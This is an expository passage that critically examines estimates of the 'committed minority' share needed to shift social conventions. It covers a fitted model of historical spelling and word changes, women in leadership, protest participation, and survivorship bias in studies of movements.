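The lowest estimates in the literature are about a hundred times smaller than the average reported by Everall and colleagues. Iacopini and colleagues write that committed minorities of 0.3 percent have imposed changes on English and Spanish, and Ashery and colleagues apply the same figure to social change.

The linguistic evidence comes from Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*. They followed 2,541 pairs of competing spellings, words and verb forms through about five million books published between 1800 and 2008. In their model, a share c of authors is committed to one form. Each of the others follows an authority, such as the Spanish Royal Academy, with probability γ, and otherwise picks a form in proportion to its current use. Without an authority, the share n of the new form changes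 from one year to the next according to

n(t + 1) = (1 − c)n(t) + c

Amato and colleagues chose the values of c and γ that best reproduced the historical curves; they did not count committed authors. The last column of the table is a new calculation from those values.

| Change | Fitted committed share | Form they are committed to | Years to complete half of the remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|
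| Spelling reforms by the Spanish Academy | 0.6% | Old | 3 |
| American spellings in dictionaries, such as "center" | 0.3% | Old | 30 |
| Spanish "sólo" instead of "solo" | 2% | New | 30 |
| Spanish past subjunctive in "-ra" instead of "-se" | 0.5% | New | 140 |
| American words instead of British ones, such as "garbage" | 0.2% | New | 350 |

In these results, the 0.3 percent of authors who kept to the old British spellings were on the losing side. The committed shares on the winning side range from 0.2 to 2 percent.

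Even those are not critical masses, because any committed share above zero eventually wins, as in the voter model, and a smaller one only takes longer. The 0.2 percent therefore describes how slowly the language changed, not how many people were needed to change it. The equation gives the same curve without any committed authors if 0.2 percent of the remaining uses of "rubbish" turn into "garbage" each year for some other reason, such as the popularity of American films.

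The review by Everall and colleagues also includes the study by Amato and colleagues among its empirical sources. The same books thus serve as evidence that 0.3 percent is enough and also contribute to an average of 27 or 28 percent. The 0.3 percent is a fitted rate of commitment, while the average is based on how common the new form was when its use was growing fastest.

The other figure of 0.3 percent, one committed person in a population of 327, comes from the simulation by Iacopini and colleagues. The contacts are real, recorded by sensors that pupils at a French secondary school wore, but the pupils' change of convention was only simulated. The simulation used a probability of agreement of 0.336, just above the level at which the old convention would collapse without any committed people.

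### Women in leadership and people in the streets

At the other end of the range, 30 percent is a common figure for the share of women needed to change how an organisation's leadership treats them. Iacopini and colleagues describe this figure as a hypothesis from qualitative research, and mention related work that proposes nearly 40 percent. But Ashery and colleagues later list the range among real-world observations.

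These studies count women, not people committed to a new convention. Some women in senior posts may be content with the existing convention, and some men may want to change it. If women held 30 percent of a board's seats and a third of them would insist on change whatever the others did, committed women would make up 10 percent of the board. The order of events is also uncertain. A company that has already begun to treat women better will probably appoint more of them, so a changed culture may be a cause of the 30 percent share rather than its result.

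*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* gives 3.5 percent as the low end of its range, citing the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied mass campaigns against governments, and the figure is the share of the population taking part at a campaign's peak. Many of those people are conditional cooperators who joined because many others already had. The number who would have joined if no one else had must be far smaller, and it is unknown.

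In the naming game, the share of committed members can be much smaller than the share of conversations in which the new word is used. When the committed share is just below the critical 10 percent, another 10 percent of the population know only the new word and 16 percent know both words. Someone who recorded conversations would hear the new word about 27 percent of the time. A historian with only those recordings might conclude that the critical mass is a quarter of the population, although a committed tenth is enough.

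### The movements nobody studies

Historical examples are also weak evidence because people mostly remember the successes. Xie and colleagues name the suffragettes and the civil-rights movement as precedents, and both prevailed, but showing that a threshold exists also requires evidence that smaller minorities fail and that larger ones usually succeed.

Suppose 1,000 movements each have the support of a committed 1 percent, and 20 of them succeed. Someone who studies only those 20 will correctly report that 1 percent can be enough, but a new movement of the same size would have a 2 percent chance of success. Real movements may well fail that often. Nearly all the electronic petitions that Margetts and colleagues examined attracted little support, and a history of protest would mention few of these failures.

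The successful movements may also have had advantages other than their size. In the naming game, a minority below the critical share can win through a run of luck, and in the conformity model a small minority can win when there is enough turmoil. The smallest minority that ever succeeded was therefore probably lucky or faced a majority that was about to change anyway.

Researchers could get a better field estimate by starting before the outcome is known. They could follow many new energy cooperatives, including those that never get beyond a first meeting, and ask early on who would pay even if nobody else did. People may not do what they say in a survey, so researchers would need to check the answers against who actually paid while the cooperative was still losing money. None of the field studies described here has counted committed members in this way.
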